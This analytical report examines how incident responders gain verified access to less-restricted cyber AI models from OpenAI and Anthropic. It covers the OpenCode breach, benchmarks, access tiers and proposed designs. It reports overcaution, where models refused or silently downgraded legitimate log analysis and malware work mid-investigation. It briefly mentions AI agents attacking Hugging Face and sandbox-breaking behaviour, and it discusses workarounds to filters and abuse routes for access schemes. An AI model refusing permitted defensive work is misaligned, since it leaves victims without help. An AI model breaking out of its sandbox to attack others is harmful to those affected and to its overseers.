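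One of the published examples asks for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can let a thief into an account without its password. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue. A company testing its own defences might want such a program, but an incident responder would more often need to know what one had taken from a particular machine.

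The published description of the benchmark mentions no intruder's logs or captured malware, the materials Blue is supposed to help with, so the benchmark does not measure how often Blue refuses incident response. A responder using Blue may get far more than 2% of requests answered, but OpenAI has given no figure for incident response.

OpenAI does not say how many requests the test contained, how it chose them or how it decided that an answer was complete. Without the number of requests, readers cannot tell whether the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% is chance. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because it is internal. The test also does not measure misuse. A model that helped everyone, including criminals, would score 100%, so the 95% is good news only if OpenAI's checks keep attackers out of Red.

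A model that refuses less is not always better at security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because it wrote shorter reports, according to OpenAI. On a harder exploit benchmark with a 300-turn limit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue performed best.

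OpenAI has good reason to limit who gets Red. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in the core of a popular operating system. They also found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. A criminal with a stolen Red account could look for the same kinds of flaws without reporting them.

### Hired responders and the partner programme

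OpenAI's rules are awkward for the outside firms that many victims call in. Users may apply Daybreak only to systems they own or have explicit permission to analyse, and they may not extend it to customers, external users or "customer-facing workflows".

Suppose a hospital hires a small incident response firm that already has Blue. The hospital has authorised the firm to read its logs, so the firm seems to satisfy the permission rule. But OpenAI says on the same help page that customers can't use Daybreak for their own customers, and it directs such work to its partner programme. A cautious firm would probably conclude that it can't use Blue for the hospital.

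The hospital's own approval might not solve the problem, because the firm's staff are external users. A hospital employee could perhaps submit the requests and pass on the answers, but that would be slow, and the employee might not understand the malware. But the restriction has a purpose. If approved firms could lend their access freely, OpenAI would not know who was using its models.

The partner programme, which OpenAI expanded in August, gives some firms a way around the restriction. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including Accenture, IBM, PwC, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. These partners can use Blue or Red in security products and in customer work, including incident response. The partner keeps control of the model and agrees the limits of each job with the customer.

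This arrangement helps establish authorization as well as identity. A partner that has signed a contract with a hospital knows which systems the hospital has allowed it to examine, while OpenAI would otherwise have to take the hospital's word for it. The partner can also give experienced responders access to the model. By September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models.

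The programme helps most if the victim already has a contract with one of these companies. A victim that relies on a small local firm gains nothing until that firm becomes a partner. Smaller firms can apply, but OpenAI has not said how long admission takes.

### The attack on OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent developed by the company Anomaly. Anomaly's chief executive claimed in July 2026 that OpenCode had about 13 million monthly users. The company also runs OpenCode Console, an online service where a team can store its secret keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so that members can use the models without seeing the keys.

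On the night of 16 October, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the keys of 1.4% of Console users may have been exposed. OpenCode emailed those users the next morning and told them to cancel their keys. Keys stored only on users' own computers were not at risk. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) adds that OpenCode notified the three AI companies.

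Several users reported charges they did not recognise, and one of them put the loss at $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. It linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", meaning an attempt to collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Some developers objected that this described what a thief might do with the keys, not how the thief got them. OpenCode has not explained the connection, named a suspect or said how the intruder got in.

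The attacks continued after the breach. On 18 October, Anomaly co-founder Dax Raad wrote on X that attackers had been "non stop trying to attack our systems" for the previous 48 hours. Raad also reported attacks on a personal account. There is no public evidence that the attackers broke in again.

### Refusals while the attack continued

The fullest account of the refusals is in FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Raad's posts. Raad argued that defenders now need AI agents working around the clock because attackers already have them. OpenCode's team was using leading AI models to investigate, and Raad confirmed to another developer, Rhys Sullivan, that the models' cybersecurity safeguards had hindered the investigation. The models worked at first but began refusing partway through, which Raad found very frustrating. The situation improved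 after OpenAI gave the team access to Daybreak Blue.

One would expect a refusal partway through from a filter that considers the whole conversation. As an agent reads more logs, its context fills up with attack commands and exploit code, so a later request may cross a threshold that an earlier one did not. FintecDaily presents this explanation as fact but cites no evidence for it. The article also says thieves ran up charges on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which is a reason for some caution about its technical details.

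OpenCode's attackers were still active when the refusals came, whereas the team at Hugging Face had already cut off the intruders. A stalled investigation could have left a second entry point undiscovered or given the attackers more time with a stolen key. Nobody has reported that either happened.

The evidence is otherwise very limited. It consists of a few social media posts by one member of the affected company, most of them available only through press accounts. The posts do not establish which company's models refused, how many requests failed, what the requests contained or how many hours the team lost. If the refusals came from Claude, Daybreak would have helped only by giving the team a different model to use.

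It is also unclear how long OpenCode waited for Blue. The break-in happened on the night of 16 October and FintecDaily published its article early on 20 October, so OpenAI must have granted access within a little over three days of the breach. Nobody has said when the team applied, so the wait may have lasted only hours. The two companies were already in contact about the stolen keys, and it is not known whether OpenCode used the ordinary application or asked someone at OpenAI.

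Even so, OpenAI approved a team during an attack, which its published rules do not promise. The improvement Raad described also suggests that Blue helps with real investigations, despite its 2% score on OpenAI's benchmark. But the team could probably have switched to a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did, because OpenCode's customers also used models from companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to FintecDaily. No account says whether the team tried.

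OpenCode's business could have complicated its approval, because it passes customers' requests to AI models and OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in services for customers. In June, OpenAI wanted applicants to dedicate an entire account to internal security work. By November, it also allowed a company to enable Daybreak for internal projects within an account that served customers, which is much easier to arrange during an incident than moving to a new account.

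### Emergency support for water utilities

After a series of attacks on US water systems in 2026, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that fixes worked while the water systems kept running.

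A small utility may need technical assistance more than credits, because it may have nobody who can judge whether a model's account of malware is right or safely apply a fix to equipment that controls pumps. OpenAI does not say how many utilities accepted, how much they received or how soon the help arrived. It is also unclear whether the $1 million was a total or a limit for each recipient, and whether anyone used Daybreak to trace an intruder, since the work OpenAI describes is mostly finding and repairing flaws.

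On 3 September OpenAI announced a much larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed for defenders to use within six months. The commitment prioritises essential services such as water and electricity, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page was still advertising the credits in October. The company also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies, including hospitals and schools, during cyber incidents. Such a group could help a town's water department that has never dealt with OpenAI.

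### Who gets help quickly

Organisations that already have approval are in the best position, as long as they have switched Daybreak on and tested it. Customers of a partner company can also get help without applying to OpenAI themselves. For everyone else, getting access quickly seems to depend on attracting OpenAI's attention. Hugging Face got access after OpenAI's own agents attacked it. OpenCode has millions of users and was already talking to OpenAI about the breach. The water utilities provide an essential service, and the attacks on them had become a national concern.

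A medium-sized manufacturer with none of these advantages would have to use the ordinary application, which has no stated deadline. Organisations outside the United States may also wait longer for subsidised help, because OpenAI offered it in the United States first and in September planned to extend it to partner countries in the following weeks. A freelance responder can get Blue but not Red, and may not be allowed to use Blue for clients.

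OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing how long applicants wait, with separate figures for those who apply during a live incident. Until it does, the public record will consist mostly of cases in which prominent victims gained access, because a small company that applied during an attack and heard nothing for a week would be unlikely to make the news.

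## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and restricted Mythos models

Anthropic still sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for approved users. Most Mythos users get approval through the Cyber Verification Program, which also relaxes the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes target waiting times, so we can estimate what access a company under attack could get and when.

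### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected companies use the unreleased Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The first 50 or so partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, so a small manufacturer had little chance of joining by that standard.

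In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, but Fable's early blocks were so broad that Anthropic was probably blocking extra requests to make up for an imprecise filter.

After the export-control shutdown in June, Anthropic looked for ways to offer Mythos without letting people talk to it directly. In August it let Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. It also began building the model into partners' security tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that someone with direct access can steer a model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or an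 alert poses much less risk. This approach works well for routine jobs but less well for a live incident, because a responder has to ask unplanned questions about unfamiliar malware.

Until October, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet, so approval in July would not have relaxed Fable's filters for Hugging Face. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which included Mythos 5.1. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 after releasing it on 9 November.

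A verified team may lose little by using Opus instead of Mythos. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The test did not cover investigating an intrusion.

### What Fable's filters are meant to block

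In July, Anthropic described four categories that it trains Fable's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, persistence, spreading between machines | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
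| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The blocks that Hugging Face met were probably false positives even under Anthropic's own definition, since the responders were analysing logs and reverse-engineering malware. But real investigations mix benign and prohibited work. A responder who repairs a broken malware sample so it will run in a sandbox is reverse-engineering it, which is benign, and also debugging it, which Anthropic prohibits.

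Complaints that Fable 5 interfered with ordinary defensive work began as soon as it came out. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable had rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* reported that Matt Suiche, a veteran security specialist, said even a request for secure code led to a downgrade. He suspected that the filter reacted to keywords.

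Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. This happens automatically in most of Anthropic's own applications, but customers who connect their own software have to set it up, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. A security team that has built its own investigation tool should check before an incident that this is set up, because otherwise a block could stop the tool.

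Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Fable's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, even after the 60% cut that came with Fable 5.1 in September. In early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%, according to Pogorelec. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the September figure counts false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, while the later one counts all blocks. Neither measures the share of legitimate requests that Fable still refuses.

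### Joining the programme

The table gives the tiers as Anthropic described them after the release of Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
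| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a reply | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Most incident responders need only Defense Access. An exploit used to test a patch is again the uncertain case, because it could count as checking a vulnerability (Defense) or developing an exploit (Red Team).

An individual applicant needs a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work. They also confirm that they use multi-factor sign-in and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

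If keys had expired after seven days, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates would have lost use of the stolen key sooner, unless they could also steal its replacement.

Anthropic considers more than an applicant's identity. It may reject an organisation if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if a government might force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

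Anthropic bars even approved users from asking for help with mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference, and it forbids any request with "stated malicious intent". Responders rarely need such help, but they do submit text that other people wrote. The OALABS logs, for example, included an intruder's questions about making money from stolen data, and a filter might treat a quoted question as the responder's own.

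Members must normally let Anthropic store their data to check for misuse. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic not to store their data. Organisations can now keep this exemption for internal work if it already covers Fable or Mythos. Others must accept storage, although Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations hold the data in their own cloud systems. Fable requires 30 days' retention by default, and Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff may review stored conversations. Where possible, responders should therefore remove or replace any working passwords in an intruder's logs before submitting them.

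The rules for hired responders are clearer than OpenAI's. Approval for any tier covers only a firm's own systems, but the firm can then apply to offer a "managed service", and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic approves each service rather than each client, so a firm with an approved service should be able to take on a new victim at once. The firm's staff must operate the model, and the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The service covers systems that the client owns or operates, which seems to exclude a third party's server where an intruder has stored stolen files.

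### What practitioners say about verification

Some users have complained that models from Anthropic and OpenAI still behaved inconsistently after verification, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of a TechCrunch article. The same request could reportedly get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. Antipov attributes the complaints to unnamed people in the industry. The article dates from July, before Anthropic introduced its tiers, but Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some blocks.

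The named critics in the article do different kinds of work:

- Chris Anley is chief scientist at NCC Group, a security consultancy. Anley argued that it is hard to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it.
- Paolo Stagno is technical director of Crowdfense, which develops exploits. Stagno's colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and do their exploit work on local models.
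- Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM.

Crowdfense keeps its exploit work local so that the material stays in-house. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would probably not move that work back to a hosted model even if the filters were looser. Anley's testers have a stronger claim to verified access, but they can usually plan their work around a two-week wait. An incident responder has less time and often asks for something less dangerous.

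In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), Herman Õunapuu, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. Õunapuu objected to waiting several business days for approval, handing over an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention, all with no guarantee of acceptance. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on a European host, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

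Õunapuu does not mention applying, so the post is evidence of what deters people from the programme but not of how it treats applicants. The objection about waiting is consistent with Anthropic's early October target of seven business days, which it has since cut to two days for Defense Access. The objection about retention is only partly right, because some organisations are exempt. The basic complaint is still fair, because Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws as benign work that needs no verification. The remedy for this block is therefore a better filter rather than an identity check.

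Anthropic's case for checking identity is stronger for exploit work, where a classifier cannot determine who authorised a test. A passport does not show this either, so Anthropic has to rely on what applicants say and on monitoring their use of the model. That monitoring is also why it wants to keep their data.

Õunapuu also makes the asymmetry argument. Anthropic accepts that its lead is temporary. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restricting Mythos gives defenders time to fix flaws first, but much of that advantage will disappear between December 2026 and June 2027 by that forecast.

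Some members are satisfied. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief that verified access let its teams reason about attack paths in as much depth as an attacker would. ArmorCode was promoting its own use of the programme, so his statement is weak evidence about how often approved users are still blocked. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. Those measurements would be better evidence if teams published them.

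### A small company on a Friday night

Suppose a wholesaler with 40 staff pays for Claude's Team plan but has never applied for verification. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, its only IT administrator finds that an unfamiliar program on a file server is sending data to an address abroad. The administrator disconnects the server without needing AI, but then needs to know what the program does and where else it is.

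Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are available immediately. Either should help sort the logs, and Anthropic also intends Fable to help reverse-engineer the malware. If a filter flags a question to Fable, it is rerouted to Opus 4.8, which may be good enough for common malware.

The administrator can also start an application for Defense Access, but only an owner of the company's Claude account may submit it. The administrator has to reach that owner, who needs a passport and the company's registration number and must confirm that staff use multi-factor sign-in. If staff don't use it, the company has to set it up before the owner can submit the application. Nobody can edit the form after submission. Anthropic emails its decision, which an intruder with access to the company's email could read, but the owner can also check the result on Anthropic's website.

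The two-day target makes a reply due on Sunday night if weekends count, or on Tuesday if only working days do. Anthropic does not specify which, and its reply may be a request for more information. Under the target Anthropic gave in early October, the attacked company could have waited until the Tuesday after that, eleven days after the discovery. Anthropic's published targets include no faster route for companies under attack.

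After approval, every user on the Team plan automatically gets access, including to Mythos. A company that uses Claude through an outside cloud provider would wait about five more business days for Mythos.

| Source of help | Friday night | Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 with normal safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Access | No | Possibly |
| Red Team Access | No | No, because the Team plan does not qualify |
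| Hired firm already approved for client work | Yes | Yes |
| Hired firm approved only for internal work | Not with relaxed safeguards | Probably not, since client approval takes about a week |
| Open-weight model on a rented service | Yes | Yes |

The wholesaler's best chance of getting Mythos that night is to hire a firm that already has approval for client work. If it cannot find one, it can rent an open-weight model, as Õunapuu did, which doesn't require the hardware that Hugging Face had. Switching is therefore easier for small companies than the Hugging Face case suggested, but the administrator would be sending the intruder's data to a new supplier and would have to judge an unfamiliar model's answers alone. If the company waited for Defense Access before starting, the intruder would have the weekend to use any stolen passwords that the company had not yet changed.

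## Designs for verified defender access, tested on one incident

OpenAI and Anthropic built their schemes mainly for teams that apply before an attack. A responder who first contacts either company during one may wait days, although there are several ways to shorten or avoid the wait.

The general strategy, called differential access, is to give defenders earlier or fuller use of an AI model than everyone else, so that they gain more from it than attackers do. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in the national security publication Lawfare that they coined the term in a 2025 report. An AI developer can promote low-risk abilities to everyone, restrict riskier ones to vetted users, and keep the most dangerous for a handful of defenders. It can choose those defenders based on how much damage an attack on them would do to others and how well they can guard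 what they receive. A company with an intruder in its network does badly on the second measure, because the intruder may already be using its accounts.

The table compares six designs. OpenAI and Anthropic already check people and organisations, and both let some security firms use their models for clients. Neither offers a standard service based on proof of control or on declaring an emergency, so the rows for those designs describe how such a service could work.

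| Design | What the provider checks | Time to access | What it opens | What the log contains | Who misses out | How an attacker could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the person | Photo ID, often a selfie or security key | Two days at Anthropic; no stated time at OpenAI | Defensive work | Name and requests | People without the right ID | Steal an approved account |
| Checking the organisation | Registration, security practices, type of work | Two days to several weeks | Defensive work, and exploits at higher tiers | Organisation, user and requests | New or obscure organisations | Use a front company or a stolen staff account |
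| Proof of control | An action that only an administrator can take | Minutes | Work on the verified system | System, proof and requests | Victims locked out of their own systems | Pass the test with stolen administrator rights |
| Response firm or national team | The firm in advance; the firm then checks the client | Hours with a contract, perhaps days without | Whatever the firm's approval covers | Client, agreed scope and requests | Victims that no approved firm or team serves | Break into one firm to reach its access |
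| Emergency access | A registered account and a declared incident | Minutes, with a review afterwards | Analysis of attack artefacts | Declaration, named person and requests | Anyone who has not registered | Declare a false emergency and finish before the review |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Nothing | Minutes if ready, weeks if not | Everything the model can do | Whatever the owner records | Teams without money or expertise | Download the same model |

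### Checking people and organisations

An identity check gives the provider someone to hold responsible, but it does not establish that the person is authorised to examine a particular server. The check can also fail for trivial reasons at night, because Anthropic accepts only physical government documents, not a driving licence on a phone or an employee badge. Individual approval covers only one person, so three freelancers working through the night would each need their own.

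By verifying an organisation, a provider can cover a whole team and ask for evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce. For exploit work, Anthropic accepts as evidence a testing firm's full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. An attacker could still buy a dormant company or steal an employee's account, but a newly invented firm would probably fail these checks.

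If an applicant for one of Anthropic's higher tiers qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application. During an incident, providers could similarly allow malware analysis after a quick check and exploit development after a full one.

An approved team can still lose access during an incident. Anthropic limits exploit work to 75 users and, in its developer console, counts every administrator toward that limit. If adding colleagues puts a company over the limit, all its workspaces lose their relaxed safeguards until it removes someone.

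Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that restricting a model to selected defenders makes their access a valuable target. The model's security then depends on the developer, its contractors and every organisation given access. A provider that approves applicants during an attack risks admitting the intruder instead of the victim. It could reduce that risk by phoning the victim on a number it finds independently and granting access only through a new account, which the responder uses from a clean device.

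Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout of log storage in the customer's own cloud. A hospital might prefer this to leaving patient data with an AI company. But an intruder who controls the hospital's cloud might read the responders' requests and learn what they have found, so the hospital should keep these logs in a separate account.

### Proof of control over the affected systems

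Online services often confirm that someone controls a website by asking them to publish a code on it. Anthropic has a similar test for customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. For example, an applicant with an Amazon account creates a verification role in that account, which requires administrator rights. Anthropic uses the test to link the account to an application and doesn't treat it as a reason to relax safeguards, but an AI provider could use it for both purposes.

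In a live incident, the responder would name the cloud account the intruder had entered, and the AI provider would issue a one-time command. Once the responder had run it, the provider would relax refusals for work inside that account. The process could take minutes and run at any hour without staff. It would also give the provider some evidence that the responder had permission to work in the account, which a passport check cannot provide.

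An intruder with administrator rights in the company's cloud account could also run the command and pass the test. OpenAI's agents gained similar rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. The test is safer if the company sets it up before any attack. It could also rely on something an intruder is less likely to have, such as the account that pays the cloud bill, and alert every registered administrator when someone uses it.

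Control of a system also does not prove that a piece of malware came from it. An attacker can cheaply open a cloud account, truthfully prove control of it, and paste in unfinished malware for the model to fix. The provider should therefore relax refusals only for work that it can tie to the verified system, such as searching its logs or testing a patch on it. An agent that runs inside the account is easier to confine than a chat window, though a user could still copy an exploit and use it against another system.

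Some genuine victims would fail verification. Ransomware may have locked them out of their administrator accounts, or the affected machines may be in a back office with no link to the cloud.

### Response firms and national teams

A provider can do the slow checking before an incident by approving response firms, which then check their own clients. Once a victim signs a contract, the firm starts work with the access it already has. Under OpenAI's partner programme, the safeguards can include a defined scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the job. The arrangement settles who authorised the work and gives the victim experienced staff who can judge whether a model's account of the malware makes sense.

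The arrangement has wide support. In August 2026, OpenAI and more than 150 organisations published an open letter calling for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI and practical help through trusted security providers. The letter also urged governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, according to the broadcaster DW.

National and regional response teams could serve victims that cannot afford a private firm. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center's pilot with OpenAI gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders Daybreak access and guided training. The pilot focuses on checking and fixing flaws, but the centre could also keep a few approved analysts on call for intrusions.

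Staffing is the main constraint. A single attack on widely used software can hit hundreds of organisations at once, and each needs experienced people as well as a model. The US government has become less able to help after cutting about a third of the staff of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2025, according to DW.

Access also varies by country. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in June that British and European institutions had received or been offered the restricted cyber models, but most of the world had no access. Both companies have since admitted many more users, but a national team without approval still has no access to pass on to its country's hospitals.

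A break-in at an approved firm could be worse than one at an ordinary customer, because the intruder might gain access to a model with relaxed restrictions and to evidence from many clients' intrusions, including passwords the clients had not yet changed.

### Emergency access with later review

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem with patient records. A doctor in an emergency department may need the record of an unconscious patient who is not assigned to them. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining electronic records in an emergency, and to log activity in the systems that hold them. Many record systems include a "break the glass" function, where the doctor clicks past a warning, often gives a reason, and sees the record at once. The hospital can review the access later and discipline anyone who looked without good cause.

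The later review deters misuse because the hospital knows its doctors and can punish them. An AI provider has much less power over a stranger who signed up that evening with a stolen card. It could gain more by having companies prove their identity and name their responders before any incident. A registered company would get relaxed access only after one of those responders declared an incident.

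A declaration might open access for 72 hours. During that time the model would decode malware, explain captured exploits and list the places where an intruder could hide. The provider would notify the company's other administrators immediately, record every request, and have someone review the case within a day. The export-control exclusion for incident response also lets people act before they are checked.

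A review a day later cannot stop a fast attack. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The emergency setting should therefore exclude the most dangerous help, such as writing a new exploit or controlling machines outside the company. A responder who needed an exploit to test a patch would still have to wait for a person to approve it.

The provider would need reviewers on duty at weekends. Anthropic already has a team that watches for reports of jailbreaks at all hours, so round-the-clock review is feasible for at least one large company. The system would weaken if responders declared an emergency whenever a filter annoyed them, because reviewers would have too many cases to notice one from an attacker.

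The closest real examples are OpenAI's help for OpenCode and for US water utilities, but OpenAI has not published rules that would let another victim claim the same help.

### Running an open-weight model

The remaining option requires no provider's permission. Cisco Talos argues that security teams need "operational sovereignty", meaning the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. This differs from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how organisations treat it. Talos accepts safeguards but wants the security team to set them, so that a supplier's policy change cannot break the team's tools overnight.

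Hardware is the biggest obstacle to running a model as large as GLM-5.2, the one Hugging Face used. It has 744 billion parameters, according to the news site Forkast. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only some of them for each piece of text. That saves computation but not much memory, because the machine normally has to hold all of them in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up about 1.5 terabytes. noze identifies Hugging Face's compressed version as one that Nvidia published in a 4-bit format, which reduces the total to roughly 370 gigabytes before overheads. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors could hold that, with room for the logs under analysis.

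A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough for this kind of investigation. Their combined memory of 512 gigabytes makes that plausible, but the reader gave no speeds or test results. Another reader asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough. It would fit on one good graphics card, but Hugging Face used a model more than 25 times as large, so its experience doesn't show whether the smaller one could do the work.

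Cisco Talos describes four ways to get an unfiltered model:

- An organisation can run a model on its own hardware or a dedicated private cloud. It gets full control, but buying graphics processors can take months.
- It can place a model of its choice on a rented service. This avoids the hardware, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and a shared service may bring back the filters and the privacy problem.
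- It can keep a hosted model for daily work and add a gateway that sends refused requests to a smaller model it controls.
- The members of an industry group can pay for a shared model. They would have to agree on rules for using it, and during an attack on the whole industry they would all need it at once.

During a live incident, the gateway would keep the delay from a refusal to seconds, but only if it detected the refusal. The phrase-matching program in the student competition study often got refusals wrong. The gateway could also miss a silent switch to a weaker model, like those that Davidovich and colleagues found with Fable 5.

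SANS recommends renting for most organisations. It advises a small team to arrange capacity with a supplier in advance, get internal approval for it, and connect it through simple software that works with any model. Its free Protocol SIFT framework, still a proof of concept, links AI agents to more than 200 incident response tools. Valeska Bloch, a lawyer, gives company boards similar advice. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch compares a trusted self-hosted model to backups and forensic tools, which a company also has to prepare before it needs them.

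Owning the hardware also keeps the intruder's files and any working passwords in-house, as it did at Hugging Face, while renting sends them to another company.

An open-weight model may also be weaker than a hosted one. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite an estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. GLM-5.2 still decoded most of the payloads at Hugging Face, but the gap might matter for malware that only the newest models can analyze. A cheaper model may even be the better choice for reading thousands of log entries, since Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at about 25 times that of smaller models.

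Some US policymakers worry about reliance on Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone could exploit later, but argues that banning these models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had just refused to help.

An organisation can prevent a model from sending data abroad by running it on a machine without internet access. It is harder to rule out that the model was trained to overlook a particular group's malware, which would matter most to victims of Chinese state hackers. According to SANS, Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not yet checked its fallback model for hidden behaviour. A team could run old cases through both the model and one from another country, compare their answers, and have a person confirm any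 finding that a machine was clean.

### One weekend, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder enters a company's production systems at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and moves as fast as OpenAI's agents did. The company has a small security team and pays for a hosted model with ordinary safeguards.

At 3 a.m., an alert wakes a responder, who disconnects the affected machine. This requires no AI. According to SANS, no alert reached anyone on call at Hugging Face that weekend.

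At 4 a.m., the responder has thousands of commands and a pile of scrambled payloads, and the hosted model refuses to decode the payloads. If the company or the individual responder already has approval, the responder turns on the relaxed setting and continues. A tested open-weight model would also work.

**4:15 a.m.** If the provider offered emergency access and the company had registered, the responder could declare an incident and begin decoding. Proof of control would take about as long, but the provider would have to decide whether to trust an administrator account on a network with an intruder in it.

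**5 a.m.** A prepared team is starting to learn which passwords and keys the intruder took. A simple search might miss most of them, as it did at Hugging Face. If the company has a contract with an approved response firm, the firm's analyst has probably joined and is waiting for copies of the logs.

**10 a.m.** An unprepared company has applied for verification, if it could reach the owner of its AI account. An individual who wants access to Daybreak may still be looking for a shop that sells security keys. The company's quickest option is to rent an open-weight model. A responder with a company card and permission to use it could have one working by late morning, but would be testing it on live evidence.

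**At 3 p.m.**, thirteen hours have passed since the break-in. If the responder missed a second way in, an intruder moving at this pace could by now control several groups of servers. Everyone who relies on a new application for verified access is still waiting.

On Sunday, the intruder tries stolen credentials on the internal network. A victim without a response firm on contract may find one that day, but the firm has to agree on terms with the victim before it can look at anything.

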